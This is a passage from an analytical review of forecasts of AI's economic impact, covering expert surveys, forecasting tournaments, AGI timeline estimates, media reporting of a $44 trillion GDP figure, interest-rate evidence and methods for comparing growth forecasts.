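| AI experts, main survey | 15% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| AI experts, February panel | 23% | 4.0% | 6.0% |

The panel gave the rapid scenario a much higher probability than the main survey's respondents did, perhaps because its members answered later or were different people. Their growth forecasts were close to those of the main survey, so the modest conditional forecasts don't depend on one small group of volunteers. Different questions might still have produced different forecasts.

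The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. Respondents who expect AI far beyond its description still have to choose it, and may forecast growth for a much more extreme world than other respondents have in mind. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that three scenarios may have been too few to capture the strongest beliefs about AI progress.

They also acknowledge that each scenario combines office work with physical work, so two people could read the same description and imagine different worlds. They think this had a limited effect, because respondents who departed from the text usually did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and slower progress in robotics. That is a fair answer to why respondents disagreed, but it also means that some respondents were forecasting growth in a world with weaker robots than the rapid scenario specifies. If physical work is one of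 the main limits on growth, they might have forecast faster growth had they taken the description literally.

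## Whether experts disagree about AI or about economics

In the 2026 survey, the median economist expected US growth of 3.3–3.5% a year if AI advanced rapidly. Epoch AI's GATE model produces 30% world growth once AI can do most tasks. Cunningham compared published forecasts in autumn 2025 and concluded that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues instead concluded from their survey that people disagree mainly about what capable AI would do to the economy. Both treat the speed of adoption as a question of economics, so their conclusions don't differ simply because they define the terms differently.

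### Fourteen forecasts in one table

Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, listed five needs that people kept raising at a conference in October 2025. The first was for more forecasts of AI's economic effects, and three of the other four concerned AI's capabilities. Within weeks he followed with his own collection of forecasts, a table covering fourteen documents published between March 2023 and September 2025. For each document he gives a figure or a range for extra annual growth, along with any predictions about jobs, labour's share of income, computing and benefits to consumers. He also summarises the findings and assumptions of twelve of them. The table has no column for how capable each author assumes AI will become, or for how likely the author thinks that is.

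Karger and colleagues quote his conclusion that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." He thinks many economists in effect assume no further AI progress, and that the economic questions matter less: how much AI affects the economy now, how fast firms will adopt it, and how easily its services can replace human ones.

Sorting his entries by size gives this view some support. Twelve of the fourteen lie between 0.07 and 2.8 points a year. The other two, 18% and 30%, are the only ones from models in which machines can eventually do every task. The economist Anton Korinek co-wrote both the 2023 paper behind the 2.8 points, in which AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive, and the 2024 paper behind the 18%, in which machines take over all work. His figure rose more than sixfold when he assumed much more capable AI.

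However, the twelve low figures are not all independent. In a study of AI's effect on output and inflation, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth, based partly on Goldman Sachs's estimate. Cunningham enters their result as 2.5 points, so Goldman's estimate influences two of his rows. The International Monetary Fund's study of Europe uses Acemoglu's framework with almost the same inputs for exposure, adoption and savings, and a study of the euro area also uses his framework.

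How much of the range comes from assumptions about AI also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or in ratios. In percentage points, the twelve low estimates span less than three of the thirty. In ratios, they span most of the range, because 2.8 is forty times 0.07, while 30 is only about eleven times 2.8. Much of that fortyfold difference has little to do with future AI. As the earlier comparison showed, Acemoglu used the same formula as Aghion and Bunel and pictured roughly the same technology, but their answers were ten times apart. Percentage points are the better measure for anyone who cares about the size of the economy, and they support Cunningham's view.

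A more serious problem is that a document records what its authors calculated, which may not be what they believe. None of the current-AI estimates in the collection includes a growth rate for full automation, and neither of the two high figures comes with a probability. Comparing the documents can therefore show that different assumptions about AI are enough to produce most of the gap, but not that Acemoglu would forecast 18% or 30% growth if he expected full automation.

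### Shenk's three assumptions

Anton Shenk, writing in AI Frontiers in May 2026, divides the dispute into three questions. For each, he names forecasters on either side and the evidence he thinks would settle it.

| Question | Expect less | Expect more | Evidence to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can AI learn work that has no clear measure of success? | Acemoglu | Korinek | Whether wage gaps between occupations narrow as adoption spreads |
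| Will regulation, liability and inertia slow adoption? | OECD | Goldman Sachs | Whether adoption accelerates in regulated industries such as health care |
| Can AI automate discovery? | Economists who compare AI with electricity or computers | Aghion and Bunel, Epoch AI | Whether research output grows with computing power instead of the number of researchers |

Only the question about hard tasks is purely about AI. On Shenk's account, then, forecasters disagree about economics as well.

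But Shenk's three questions explain the published numbers less well than he suggests. Acemoglu's allowance for hard tasks lowers his ten-year estimate only from 0.66% to 0.53%, so it isn't the main reason his number is small. Shenk also understates the gap between Acemoglu and Korinek, because his "25-fold difference" compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's annual rate. The difference between their annual rates is about 250-fold.

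He attributes the gap between Goldman's 1.5 points and the OECD's roughly 0.5 to friction in the economy. But Goldman's figure is for labour productivity after widespread adoption, and the OECD's is for total factor productivity. The OECD's later estimate for labour productivity reaches 1.3 points in the most exposed countries, so friction can explain little of the gap.

Disagreement about AI's role in scientific discovery explains the gap between the forecasts least well. Aghion and Bunel exclude AI's contribution to new ideas from their 0.68-point estimate, and Epoch AI excludes general research from GATE. The 30% figure comes from multiplying labour, so differing views on automated science cannot account for it.

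Shenk's tests may still help with forecasts. Evidence that AI can diagnose patients reliably would be a reason to think highly capable AI more likely, and evidence that hospitals then use it would be a reason to expect more growth from such AI. Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points" so far, but added that predictions of explosive growth are about later years.

### Splitting one person's uncertainty by scenario

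Unlike Cunningham and Shenk, Karger and colleagues had respondents who all answered the same questions about the same scenarios, so they could measure how much of the spread in growth forecasts comes from each source. They measure spread by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Its square root is the standard deviation.

Take one forecaster who considers several scenarios. Scenario $s$ has probability $p_s$, and growth in it has mean $m_s$ and variance $v_s$. Her overall mean is $\mu$. The distance of any outcome $Y$ from $\mu$ has two parts:

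$$Y-\mu = (Y-m_s) + (m_s-\mu)$$

Squaring this gives the square of each part plus twice their product. Within a scenario, outcomes above $m_s$ balance those below it, so the product averages to zero. Averaging what remains over all scenarios gives the law of total variance:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \sum_s p_s v_s + \sum_s p_s (m_s-\mu)^2$$

The first sum is the variance *within* scenarios, which would remain even if she knew how AI would turn out. The second is the variance *between* scenarios, which comes from her uncertainty about AI. With two scenarios, one with probability $p$, the second sum simplifies to $p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)^2$.

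Karger and colleagues illustrate the method with two invented forecasters, A and B. They merge slow and moderate AI progress into one scenario.

| Forecaster | Scenario | Probability | Mean growth | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rapid | 40% | 8.0% | 0.9 |
| A | Slow or moderate | 60% | 2.0% | 0.6 |
| B | Rapid | 10% | 6.0% | 0.9 |
| B | Slow or moderate | 90% | 2.4% | 0.6 |

For A, the variance within scenarios is $0.4 \times 0.9^2 + 0.6 \times 0.6^2 = 0.54$, and the variance between them is $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 6^2 = 8.64$. About 94% of the variance in A's growth forecast would disappear if A learned which scenario would happen.

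### Splitting it again by forecaster

Karger and colleagues account for disagreement by pooling the forecasters. They treat each outcome as the result of drawing a forecaster at random, then a scenario according to that forecaster's probabilities, then a growth rate from that forecaster's range for the scenario. If A and B are equally likely to be drawn, the rapid scenario has a pooled probability of 25%. A contributes four-fifths of that because A gave the scenario four times the probability B did. Pooled mean growth is therefore $0.8 \times 8 + 0.2 \times 6 = 7.6\%$ in the rapid scenario and, by the same method, 2.24% in the other.

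Applying the law of total variance a second time, now across forecasters, splits each sum in two. Let $m_{s,i}$ and $v_{s,i}$ be forecaster $i$'s mean and variance in scenario $s$, let $m_s$ now be the pooled mean, and let $p_i$ be forecaster $i$'s probability of rapid progress. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two pooled means, here $7.6 - 2.24 = 5.36$ points. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = E[v_{s,i}] + E[(m_{s,i}-m_s)^2] + \Delta^2 E[p_i(1-p_i)] + \Delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

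where $E$ means the average over the pool. The table gives the four terms in order for A and B.

| Source of variance | Calculation | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.81 + 0.75 × 0.36 | 0.47 | 7.8% |
| Disagreement within a scenario | 0.25 × 0.64 + 0.75 × 0.038 | 0.19 | 3.1% |
| Uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 5.36² × 0.165 | 4.74 | 78% |
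| Disagreement about which scenario will occur | 5.36² × 0.0225 | 0.65 | 11% |

A and B disagree more about AI than about economics. Their different probabilities for rapid progress contribute 0.65 to the variance, more than three times the 0.19 from their different growth forecasts within scenarios. The example also shows that the method can give Cunningham's answer, since the mathematics doesn't force disagreement about AI to come out small.

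### What the survey answers gave

It was very small in the survey. The next table shows each source's share of the variance in GDP growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues also ran the calculation for economists and AI experts together.

| Group and period | Uncertainty within scenario | Disagreement within scenario | Uncertainty about scenario | Disagreement about scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
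| Economists, 2025–2029 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| AI experts, 2025–2029 | 79.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AI experts, 2045–2049 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| Both groups, 2025–2029 | 79.1% | 15.5% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| Both groups, 2045–2049 | 69.1% | 26.3% | 4.2% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance is uncertainty that would remain even if everyone held the same views. Disagreement accounts for 16.4% of the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, and nearly all of it is about growth within a given scenario. The same pattern appears in forecasts of employment, household income and wealth inequality. In every group and for every outcome, disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for less than 1% of the variance.

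Karger and colleagues describe the main source of disagreement as the economic effects of "highly capable AI systems", but their detailed results support a weaker claim. Only 5.6 percentage points of the economists' 16.1% come from the rapid scenario. The other 10.5 come from the slow and moderate scenarios, where people may differ over immigration, trade or ageing as well as AI. Two economists who disagree about whether ordinary US growth will be 1.5% or 2.5% add to the 16.1% even if they agree about AI.

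The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it also counts disagreement about which of them will happen as disagreement about economics. The researchers could not analyse the two separately because the survey asked for 10th and 90th percentiles only in the rapid scenario and unconditionally. Economists disagreed widely about how likely slow progress is, with the middle half giving it between 16.8% and 60%. The effect is probably small, because the economists' median forecasts for the two scenarios are only 0.6 points apart, and a spread of that size would account for roughly 1–2% of the total variance.

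### Why the growth gap matters so much

Disagreement about the scenario enters the formula as $\Delta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$, where $\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$ is the variance of people's probabilities, which measures how much they disagree about AI, and $\Delta$ is the extra growth they expect from rapid progress. If they expect little extra growth, even a large disagreement about AI will barely affect the result.

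Suppose a forecaster raises her probability of the rapid scenario by 20 percentage points. If she expects 3.3% growth in that scenario and 2.3% otherwise, which is close to what economists said, her expected growth rises by 0.2 points. If she instead expects 20% growth in the rapid scenario, it rises by about 3.5 points.

The published shares imply that $\Delta$ is about one percentage point for 2025–2029 and that economists' probabilities for rapid progress have a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. Disagreement of that size about AI therefore moves growth forecasts by less than a tenth of a point. Economists' growth forecasts within a scenario differ by much more, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points.

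If only the gap changed and both kinds of disagreement stayed the same, disagreement about AI and disagreement about growth within a scenario would contribute equally to the variance at a gap of about seven points. At 17.7 points, the gap between 20% and 2.3%, disagreement about AI would contribute about six times as much. Cunningham's description would fit people who agree that rapid progress would bring 20% growth but disagree about AI as much as these economists do.

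The 0.3% therefore means that economists' disagreement about AI has little effect on their growth forecasts, not that they agree about AI. The survey also found that economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability forecast slightly higher unconditional growth than the rest, but the two groups' forecasts overlap heavily. This supports Karger and colleagues' conclusion for the economists who answered. It holds for them because they expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, a belief that people who forecast explosive growth reject.

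### Forecasts the calculation leaves out

The calculation excluded some people whose forecasts might have changed the result. To find each person's range for slow or moderate progress, Karger and colleagues fitted one bell curve to the person's unconditional answers and another to their rapid-scenario answers, then worked out what range would make the two consistent. Sometimes this implied a negative variance, which is impossible, so they removed the forecast.

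A coherent forecaster can fail this check. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 9% chance, expects 20% growth from it, and otherwise expects about 2%, with a standard deviation of one point. Her unconditional 90th percentile is only about 4.3%, because the chance of rapid progress is just under 10%. A bell curve fitted to her unconditional answers has a variance of about 2, but the variance between her two scenarios alone is $0.09 \times 0.91 \times 18^2$, or about 26.5. The calculation would remove her even though her forecasts are consistent. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that a failed check may reflect the fitted curve rather than the person's beliefs.

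The paper's text says that between 11% and 21% of economists' forecasts were removed, depending on the question, but its detailed results give 7% for growth in 2025–2029. The figure for AI experts is 22%. Forecasters who combine a sizeable chance of rapid progress with very high growth are especially likely to have their forecasts removed, and the scenario matters most for them.

The researchers also capped growth at 10% so that a few extreme answers wouldn't dominate the variance. Some AI experts forecast growth well above that. The cap is reasonable for describing the group, but it treats forecasts of 10% and 30% as the same, so the calculation is not very informative about a dispute over 30% growth. The cap reduces both the measured disagreement about the effects of rapid progress and the gap between scenarios, so it isn't clear which side of the argument it helps.

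### Whether respondents pictured the same AI

The calculation also assumes that people who read the same scenario imagined the same AI. If one economist pictured capable robots and another pictured clumsy ones, the calculation would count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues concede that such differences would weaken their case against Cunningham. They reply that, judging by the written explanations, people who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction.

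The reply is persuasive for the total. Even if all 5.6 percentage points of disagreement in the rapid scenario came from experts picturing AI differently, the 10.5 points from the slow and moderate scenarios would still be larger. The reply is less secure for highly capable AI, Cunningham's subject. There, 5.6 points are attributed to disagreement about economics and 0.3 to disagreement about AI, so disagreement about AI would be larger if a little under half of the 5.6 came from different pictures of AI. The experts' written explanations make that seem unlikely, but people don't write down everything they assume.

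Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, suspects that respondents didn't fully take in the rapid scenario before forecasting its effects, and that most had thought little about AI and growth. If so, they may all have pictured weaker AI than the scenario described. This shared mistake would lower everyone's forecasts together, so it would hardly show up as disagreement. But it would shrink $\Delta$, making disagreement about AI look less important than it is. Schubert offers this as a reason for caution and has no direct evidence of what respondents imagined. However, the economists expected generative AI to assist most working hours by 2050 in the rapid scenario, which suggests that they pictured large changes.

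### How both conclusions can hold

Cunningham published his collection months before Karger and colleagues' survey results appeared, so he was not responding to them. His argument is about documents whose assumptions about AI range from chatbots to full automation, whereas nearly all the survey respondents expected modest growth however AI developed. Assumptions about AI can therefore explain most of the spread among the documents even if they explain almost none of it among the respondents.

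The survey shows that Cunningham's conclusion is incomplete. If economists disagreed with explosive-growth forecasters only about how likely highly capable AI is, they would have forecast much higher growth for the rapid scenario. Outside the survey, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu both start their debate in Asterisk from AI that can do most cognitive work, and they still disagree about growth. Moll and Imas also accept extremely capable AI but suggest growth of 4–5%.

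The survey also does not show that the wider dispute is only about economics. Combining economists with AI experts barely changed the result, but the AI experts' median growth forecast assuming rapid progress was only 3.7% for 2025–2029. The survey included few people who expect growth of 20% or 30%, and the cap would have hidden much of what they said.

The gap between a typical economist and someone who expects such growth may have no single cause. Suppose the economist gives rapid progress a 14% chance and expects 3.3% growth if it happens. A hypothetical optimist gives it a 50% chance and expects 20% growth. Both expect 2.3% otherwise. The table shows expected growth for each combination of their beliefs.

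| Chance of rapid progress | 3.3% growth if it happens | 20% growth if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 2.8% | 11.2% |

Most of the gap between the economist's forecast of 2.4% and the optimist's of 11.2% exists only because they disagree about both AI and economics. If the economist adopted only the optimist's view of AI, her forecast would rise by 0.4 percentage points. If she adopted the optimist's economics first, it would rise by 2.3 points, and then adopting the optimist's view of AI would add another 6.4. Looking only at the 0.4-point rise would therefore make the disagreement seem to be about economics.

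## Forecasting tournaments, expert panels and market prices

Forecasting tournaments and expert panels give everyone identically worded questions, so two people's answers can't differ because one was forecasting the United States and the other the world, or because they had different decades in mind. Bond markets produce a single price that reflects what many investors expect, though that price is harder to interpret.

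### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts in AI, nuclear weapons, biological risks and other fields. The institute asked them whether, in any year up to 2100, inflation-adjusted world GDP would exceed 115% of the highest figure for any earlier full year. A rebound from a slump would not count, but one year of growth above 15% would be enough. Growth of 15% is half the usual threshold for explosive growth and about five times the recent world average.

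The median superforecaster forecast fell from 5% to 2.5%, while the median AI expert forecast stayed at 25%, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, which Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives the final superforecaster median as 2.75%. The post also reports a follow-up survey that repeated the question between November 2022 and February 2023. The table compares medians from the tournament and the follow-up survey, with tournament figures only for people who took part in both.

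| Group | Tournament | People | Follow-up survey | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% | 34 | 3% | 78 |
| Experts in all fields | 16.9% | 10 | 10% | 58 |
| AI experts | 25% | 5 | 5% | 23 |

The well-known 25% forecast is the median of five people's answers. Asterisk describes the tournament's experts as 80 AI experts, which makes the figure look much more reliable than it is. When 23 AI experts answered, the gap between their forecast and the superforecasters' shrank from ninefold to less than twofold.

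The more likely explanation for the gap between the AI experts' forecasts in the tournament and the follow-up survey is that the five experts in the tournament expected fast growth more than their colleagues did. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork, so people may have thought less about their answers, but the superforecasters' median barely changed under the same conditions.

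The follow-up answers are also inconsistent. The AI experts' median probability of growth above 15% was 5% by 2100 but 15% by 2070, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. If every expert had given the later date at least as high a probability, the median for that date would have been at least as high too, so some of them must have contradicted themselves. The 2070 question called the same event "transformative AI", which may have raised their answers.

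### Whether the gap is about AGI or its effects

The growth question was unconditional, so each answer combines two beliefs. If growth this fast would need AGI, then

$$P(\text{fast growth}) = P(\text{AGI}) \times P(\text{fast growth} \mid \text{AGI})$$

where the last term is the chance of fast growth if AGI arrives. An answer of 2.75% could come from someone who thinks AGI 55% likely and gives it a 5% chance of causing such growth. It could equally come from someone who thinks AGI 5% likely and gives it a 55% chance.

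The institute asked about growth and AGI separately, but not about growth given AGI. If a group's median forecasts were one person's beliefs, dividing the probability of fast growth by the probability of AGI would give an upper bound on the probability of fast growth given AGI. The tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, while the follow-up survey asked about cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or that transforms the world as profoundly.

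| Growth above 15% | AGI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100 (tournament) | Bostrom affirms it by 2100 | 2.75 ÷ 74.8 = 4% | 25 ÷ 87 = 29% |
| By 2070 (follow-up) | Substitutes for labour by 2070 | 3.8 ÷ 13 = 29% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| By 2100 (follow-up) | Substitutes for labour by 2070 | 3 ÷ 13 = 23% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |

In the tournament, both groups thought AGI likely by 2100, so nearly all of their disagreement was about its effects. The follow-up answers for 2070 also suggest that the groups disagreed mainly about effects. In the follow-up answers for 2100, however, the groups agreed about effects, and the small remaining gap was about whether AGI will arrive by then. Since the same 23 AI experts gave both sets of follow-up answers, the tournament gives only weak support to the view that the dispute is mostly about economics.

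The institute asked conditional questions only about human extinction. In a companion post on AI risk, Hadshar reports that superforecasters put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.225%, and at 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. AI experts put the chances at 2% and 6%. The experts' estimate was therefore about nine times the superforecasters' without assuming AGI, and six times with that assumption. Although the definitions of extinction differed slightly, this suggests that the groups disagreed mostly about what AGI would do. A similar pair of questions about growth would have been far more informative than dividing one median by another.

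*How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* (2021), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus, asks how long after AGI world GDP will first be 25% higher than in every previous year. The median answer from 63 forecasters was about four years, and they gave only a 6% chance that it would take more than fifty. These forecasters evidently expect AGI to have very large effects, whenever it comes. But the wording seems to assume that such growth will happen, so people who doubt it may not have answered.

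### Why months of discussion changed few minds

The tournament encouraged participants to listen to one another by putting them in teams and offering prizes for good explanations. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for questions beyond 2030 the organisers scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Superforecasters did better at this, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. A high score may therefore show that someone knows their peers well rather than that they understand the economy of 2100.

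*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views. The institute then had 22 people with opposing views on AI spend 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments, and their forecasts still didn't converge. In the Asterisk essay, a sceptic of radical change argues that this was because the arguments on both sides were weak, and that people rely on beliefs formed over a lifetime, mostly from evidence unrelated to AI.

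Experts and superforecasters have moved closer together since then, though on a different question. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity is 8, agriculture is 9 and the rise of humans is 10. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of people who took part in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, halving the gap. The panel did not test what caused the change, but nine months of AI progress is an obvious possible cause.

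The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so most. The panel may be making the same mistake. In spring 2026, its median expert expected that by the end of the year AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured a model at 3.1 hours. Such errors are a reason to put the probability of AGI higher than these forecasters do, but they don't show whether the forecasts of its economic effects are wrong.

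### The 2050 date for AGI

The same survey asked how likely it is that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they will do so if it happens. AGI here means AI on the market that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It can cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour it matches.

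The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 and, if that happened, a median date of 2050. The unconditional probabilities in the table are the conditional probabilities for each date multiplied by 0.8, which treats the medians as one forecaster's views.

| AGI by | If it arrives before 2100 | All things considered |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
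| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The unconditional median is the year by which the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That probability is halfway between the entries for 2050 and 2065, which puts the unconditional median at roughly 2057. The Forecasting Research Institute states the condition in its text but omits it from the heading above, which gives 2050 as the median forecast. Read without the condition, the heading implies a 50% chance by 2050, but the unconditional chance is 40%.

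For growth over the next ten years, the 20% chance by 2039 is the more useful figure. Its definition still falls short of full automation, because it leaves out physical work and allows AI that costs five times as much as a person, a price at which few firms would replace their staff.

AI could also have enormous effects without meeting the definition. The panel's experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture by 2040, well above 20%. Part of the difference may arise because the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians.

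### How the $44 trillion figure lost its condition

In a lecture at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and World Bank in Bangkok on 17 October 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a figure for US GDP from the extreme scenario in the model by Korinek and colleagues. Anthropic puts GDP in that scenario at $44.4 trillion in 2030, at 2025 prices. GDP is $34.1 trillion and $36.3 trillion in the other two scenarios, and would be about $33.5 trillion without AI, so AI accounts for about $11 trillion of the $44.4 trillion.

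Clark's condition, that AI spreads through the economy in the coming year, faded as news outlets repeated the figure:

- Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026), based on a Reuters story, has the model "forecasting" the increase "under certain conditions" and doesn't mention adoption.
- The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* gives no condition about adoption and adds that output would nearly double. Growth from just over $30 trillion to $44 trillion is an increase of less than half.
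- EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) omits the condition from its headline but writes "under singularity-like conditions" in the article.

All three headlines keep the cautious word "could" but leave out what would have to happen first. EconoTimes also contrasts the figure with a survey in which roughly four in five people in every group expected little about the world to have changed by the end of 2030. The two are compatible, because people can think the next four years will probably be ordinary and still accept that GDP would reach $44 trillion if AI took over most knowledge work.

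Clark made it easier to overlook that the figure depends on a singularity, which loosely means the point at which AI's progress drives further progress and outpaces human control. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying, "The singularity is here." Someone who hears that the figure holds in a singularity, and then that the singularity has begun, will reasonably take the figure as a forecast. But the scenario also requires rapid adoption, which Clark had doubted in his NPR interview.

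He also defended the figure by pointing to faster scientific discovery, although research contributes very little to the model's gain by 2030. If AI dramatically speeds up science, that would suggest the model leaves something out, but it would give little indication of whether firms will adopt AI as fast as the scenario assumes.

### What interest rates can reveal

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more reliable than survey answers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, look for those expectations in real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. (EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know.) People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have little reason to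 save. Economists often write the basic relationship as

$$r = \delta + \gamma g$$

where $r$ is the real interest rate, $\delta$ is people's impatience, $g$ is the expected growth of their consumption and $\gamma$ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. If $\delta$ is 1% and $\gamma$ is 1, then certain growth of 2% gives a rate of 3%, and certain growth of 30% gives a rate of 31%.

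Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), develops the argument with standard asset-pricing theory.

The formula above assumes that people know what growth will be. Suppose instead that investors see a probability $p$ that AI will make them $X$ times richer in $T$ years than they would otherwise be. A bond pays the same amount in either case, but with $\gamma$ at 1, its payment is worth only $1/X$ as much to someone who is $X$ times richer. Investors will therefore pay less for the bond today, and its interest rate rises by

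$$-\frac{1}{T}\ln\left[1 - p\left(1 - \frac{1}{X}\right)\right]$$

The table applies this to a 30-year bond. In the last row, extinction makes the payment worthless.

| What investors believe | Fall in the bond's price | Rise in its annual interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 36% chance of being twice as rich | 18% | 0.66 points |
| 20% chance of being ten times as rich | 18% | 0.66 points |
| 18% chance of extinction | 18% | 0.66 points |

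Three very different beliefs produce the same interest rate, so the rate alone is not enough to separate the probability of transformative AI from its effects. The rate is also a poor measure of how explosive the growth would be, because a 20% chance of transformative AI can raise the 30-year rate by at most 0.74 percentage points, however rich AI might make people.

A 90% chance of being ten times richer would raise long-term interest rates by about 5.5 percentage points. Low long-term rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not nearly certain of transformative AI within 30 years, but weak evidence that they give it less than a one-in-five chance. Fear of stagnation could also keep rates low even if investors gave it that chance. Under the same assumptions, an 18% chance of being half as rich as expected would cancel the 0.66-point rise from a one-in-five chance of being ten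 times richer.

The main objection is that most investors may never have thought seriously about transformative AI. Chow and colleagues include market inefficiency as one of their two explanations, but they reply that anyone who believes the market is inefficient has a way to profit. Someone confident that AI will arrive soon could borrow at today's low rates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AGI and the EMH* responds that traders may ignore AI because they see no dependable way to make money from predicting it. That seems right for long-term bonds, because a trader who is correct about 2045 profits early only if other investors change their minds, and may lose money for years while waiting.

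Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that growth's effect on saving depends on the kind of growth. If people had more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them. But if AI led to new products, such as treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might value a future dollar more and save for it. Fast growth could then leave rates unchanged or lower them.

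Anyone who infers the probability of transformative AI from interest rates must also make an assumption about who will own it. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to take over their work, with the richest households controlling most of the AI. One-year rates rise to 10–16% in the baseline cases, compared with about 3% when households don't compete for that control.

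Low interest rates in early 2023 can't show what investors believe in 2026, after more than three years of rapid AI progress. A rise since then would also be ambiguous, because companies are borrowing to build data centres, which pushes rates up whether or not AI later delivers fast growth. Short-term forecasts show no sign of a boom, but that is compatible with almost any view of the 2030s. The BIS (2026), the international organisation of central banks, calls the growth outlook benign but slightly slower than in previous years.

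## How to compare two growth forecasts fairly

Before comparing two published growth figures, write down six things about each:

1. the quantity (TFP, labour productivity or GDP), and whether the figure is total growth or an addition to it
2. the region
3. the dates
4. the condition, if there is one
5. the probability the forecaster gives that condition
6. the statistic, such as a mean, a median or the result of one model run

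The next step is to convert both figures to the same units, usually percentage points of annual GDP growth. Two forecasts are comparable only if both are unconditional or both have the same condition. If a source doesn't give one of the six items, that item should be left blank to show readers what they can't determine from the comparison.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments in which people did consulting, data-analysis and management tasks with AI models of different strengths. Each year of progress in the best models cut the time a task took by 8%. The paper puts this finding into Acemoglu's framework and gets a gain of about 20% over ten years, roughly thirty times his 0.66%. But it labels the formula a GDP gain and the result productivity growth, which is a different quantity. The 20% is also a conditional forecast, not an estimate of the effect of current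 AI. It assumes that models keep improving at the same pace and that automation stays profitable, and the paper gives no probability that both will hold.

### Annual rates from ten-year gains

If productivity ends up higher by a fraction $G$ after $T$ years, the annual addition to growth is

$$g = \frac{\ln(1+G)}{T}$$

The MIT Stone Center uses this formula for the scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. A 20% gain over ten years comes to 1.8 points a year, slightly less than the 2.0 from dividing by ten, because growth compounds. The two methods give nearly the same result for Acemoglu's 0.66%. The extreme scenario's 32% GDP gain over six years comes to 4.6 points a year with the formula and 5.3 with plain division.

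Mistaking a ten-year total for an annual rate is a much bigger error. When Acemoglu's draft appeared in April 2024, the blog Marginal Revolution warned readers that his 0.71% was a ten-year total. It added that 0.71 percentage points a year would have been a plausible estimate, so a reader could easily have accepted the wrong figure.

The annual rate also applies only to the period the estimate covers, as the MIT Stone Center notes beside its calculator. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* calculates an average annual rate from each of five studies, including Acemoglu's, and uses it to project world GDP per person from 2025 to 2050. This turns Acemoglu's ten-year estimate for the United States into a 25-year estimate for the world. The error is tiny for an estimate as small as his. But if someone did the same with the 20% gain, it would grow to 58% by 2050, and nothing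 in the original calculation supports the extra 38 points.

### Why TFP and GDP growth differ

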